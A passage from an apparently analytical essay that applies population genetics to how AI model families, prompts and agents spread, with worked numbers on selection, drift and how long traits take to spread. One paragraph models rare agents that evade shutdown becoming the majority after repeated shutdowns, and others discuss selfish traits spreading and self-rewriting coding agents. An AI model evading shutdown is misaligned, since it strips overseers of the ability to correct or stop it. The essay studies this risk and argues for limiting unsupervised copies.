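Luck seems to matter most for whole model families, though this is an inference from population genetics, not a result from the debate. Suppose two families share the market equally, one gains 10% on the other in each generation of releases, and developers' choices cause as much random drift as there would be in a population of five. Over five generations, selection alone would raise the better family's share from 50% to 62%, while drift would typically move it by about 40 points in either direction. Real drift may be weaker, because companies usually build on their own models instead of picking a parent at random. But one failed training run or one regulator's decision can affect an entire family, however many copies are running.

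Selection works better on prompts and small skills, as long as people don't all copy from the same few sources. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw that are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes, which are far easier to copy than model weights.

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly because several generations could pass within minutes. Shorter generations bring results sooner, but they speed up drift as much as selection. In an agent population with an Ns (population size times selection coefficient) of 0.1, chance would largely determine which agents won, regardless of generation length.

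Control is also more likely to fail in a larger population, which is more likely to contain a rare variant that can escape. Suppose one agent in a million can sometimes evade a shutdown. A population of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one, while a population of ten million would contain about ten. If each shutdown removes 90% of ordinary agents but only half of the evasive ones, and the population regrows each time, the evasive agents would be in the majority after nine shutdowns. Limiting the number of unsupervised copies would therefore reduce the risk even where control is imperfect.

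These calculations assume that advantages stay constant, but new releases can overturn them, as probably happened to Llama. A variant with a 10% advantage needs about 96 generations to go from 1% of a large population to 99%. If a competitor's release removes that advantage after ten generations, the variant will have reached only 2.6%.

Some improvements involve no competition between copies. A developer who finds a flaw, corrects it and updates every running agent has adapted them all through design. Predicting the next change would require knowing what the developer wants and can build, and the fixation formulas would not help. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines design and selection, since its coding agents rewrite their own code and the versions that succeed produce further versions. Müller and colleagues regard it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry stresses that people chose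 the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

### Predicting the trait, the lineage and the date

A forecast that "selfish AI will dominate" is about a trait, and doesn't specify which company, model or prompt the AIs with that trait will descend from, or when they will be in the majority. Forecasting the trait, the lineage and the timing each requires different information.

It can be possible to predict which trait will spread without being able to predict which lineage will dominate, because many lineages can acquire the same trait. Suppose 100 agents in a large Wright-Fisher population independently acquire the same instruction, which gives each a 10% advantage. Each agent's line has only an 18% chance of surviving its early risks, but the chance that all 100 lines die out is less than one in a hundred million, so the instruction is practically certain to spread. If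 the agents are otherwise equal, each has only a 1% chance of eventually becoming the ancestor of the whole population.

If only one agent acquires the instruction and nobody copies it into other lineages, the instruction has the same 18% chance as the agent that carries it, so the two forecasts are equally uncertain. Predicting that a trait will spread therefore requires knowing how often it arises as well as how much it helps. For selfishness, it also requires evidence that selfish behaviour is rewarded by whoever controls copying, and Hendrycks disagrees with Boudry and Friederich on this point. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a 2026 paper by the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, finds that selection favours no alignment at all if targeting accuracy falls below a minimum.

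Harris shows that a lineage's long-run success depends on the fitness of its future descendants, not just on its fitness now. For example, lineages A and B might start at the same size. If A doubles in the first generation and then stops growing, while B doesn't grow in the first generation but grows by 50% in each later one, B is larger after three generations. Someone who compared only their growth in the first generation would have picked A. A forecast of which AI lineage will dominate would therefore have to account for models that developers haven't designed yet.

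When the best variant comes to dominate depends partly on how common it is at the start. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that choose between two actions, *a* and *b*, in each generation. The same action works for every agent in a generation, and agents that choose the other leave no offspring. If *a* works 70% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one whose members choose *a* with 70% probability. A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* worked.

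Compared with a lineage that splits its choices evenly, the 70% lineage gains about 8.6% per generation on average. It would take about 84 generations to grow from one in a thousand to half the population, and about 168 to grow from one in a million. Because chance determines which action works, the longer time has a standard deviation of about 61 generations. The model assumes the lineages are large enough that drift among individuals doesn't matter.

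Lo and Zhao find that when agents can learn, the outcome no longer depends on each lineage's starting share of the population, because agents can improve their own behaviour and pass the improvement on without waiting for a rare lineage to spread. Agents adapt even faster if they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best one, provided that learning is effective enough. If they judge the variants by the wrong standard, generating more variants leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

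Someone or something has to produce a new trait before it can spread, and how long that takes is often the hardest part to predict. If a successful new variant appears once in 500 generations on average, there is a 5% chance that it arrives within 26 generations and a 5% chance that it takes more than 1,500. For prompts that agents copy every minute, that range is 26 minutes to about 25 hours. For model families with two releases a year, it is 13 years to about 750.
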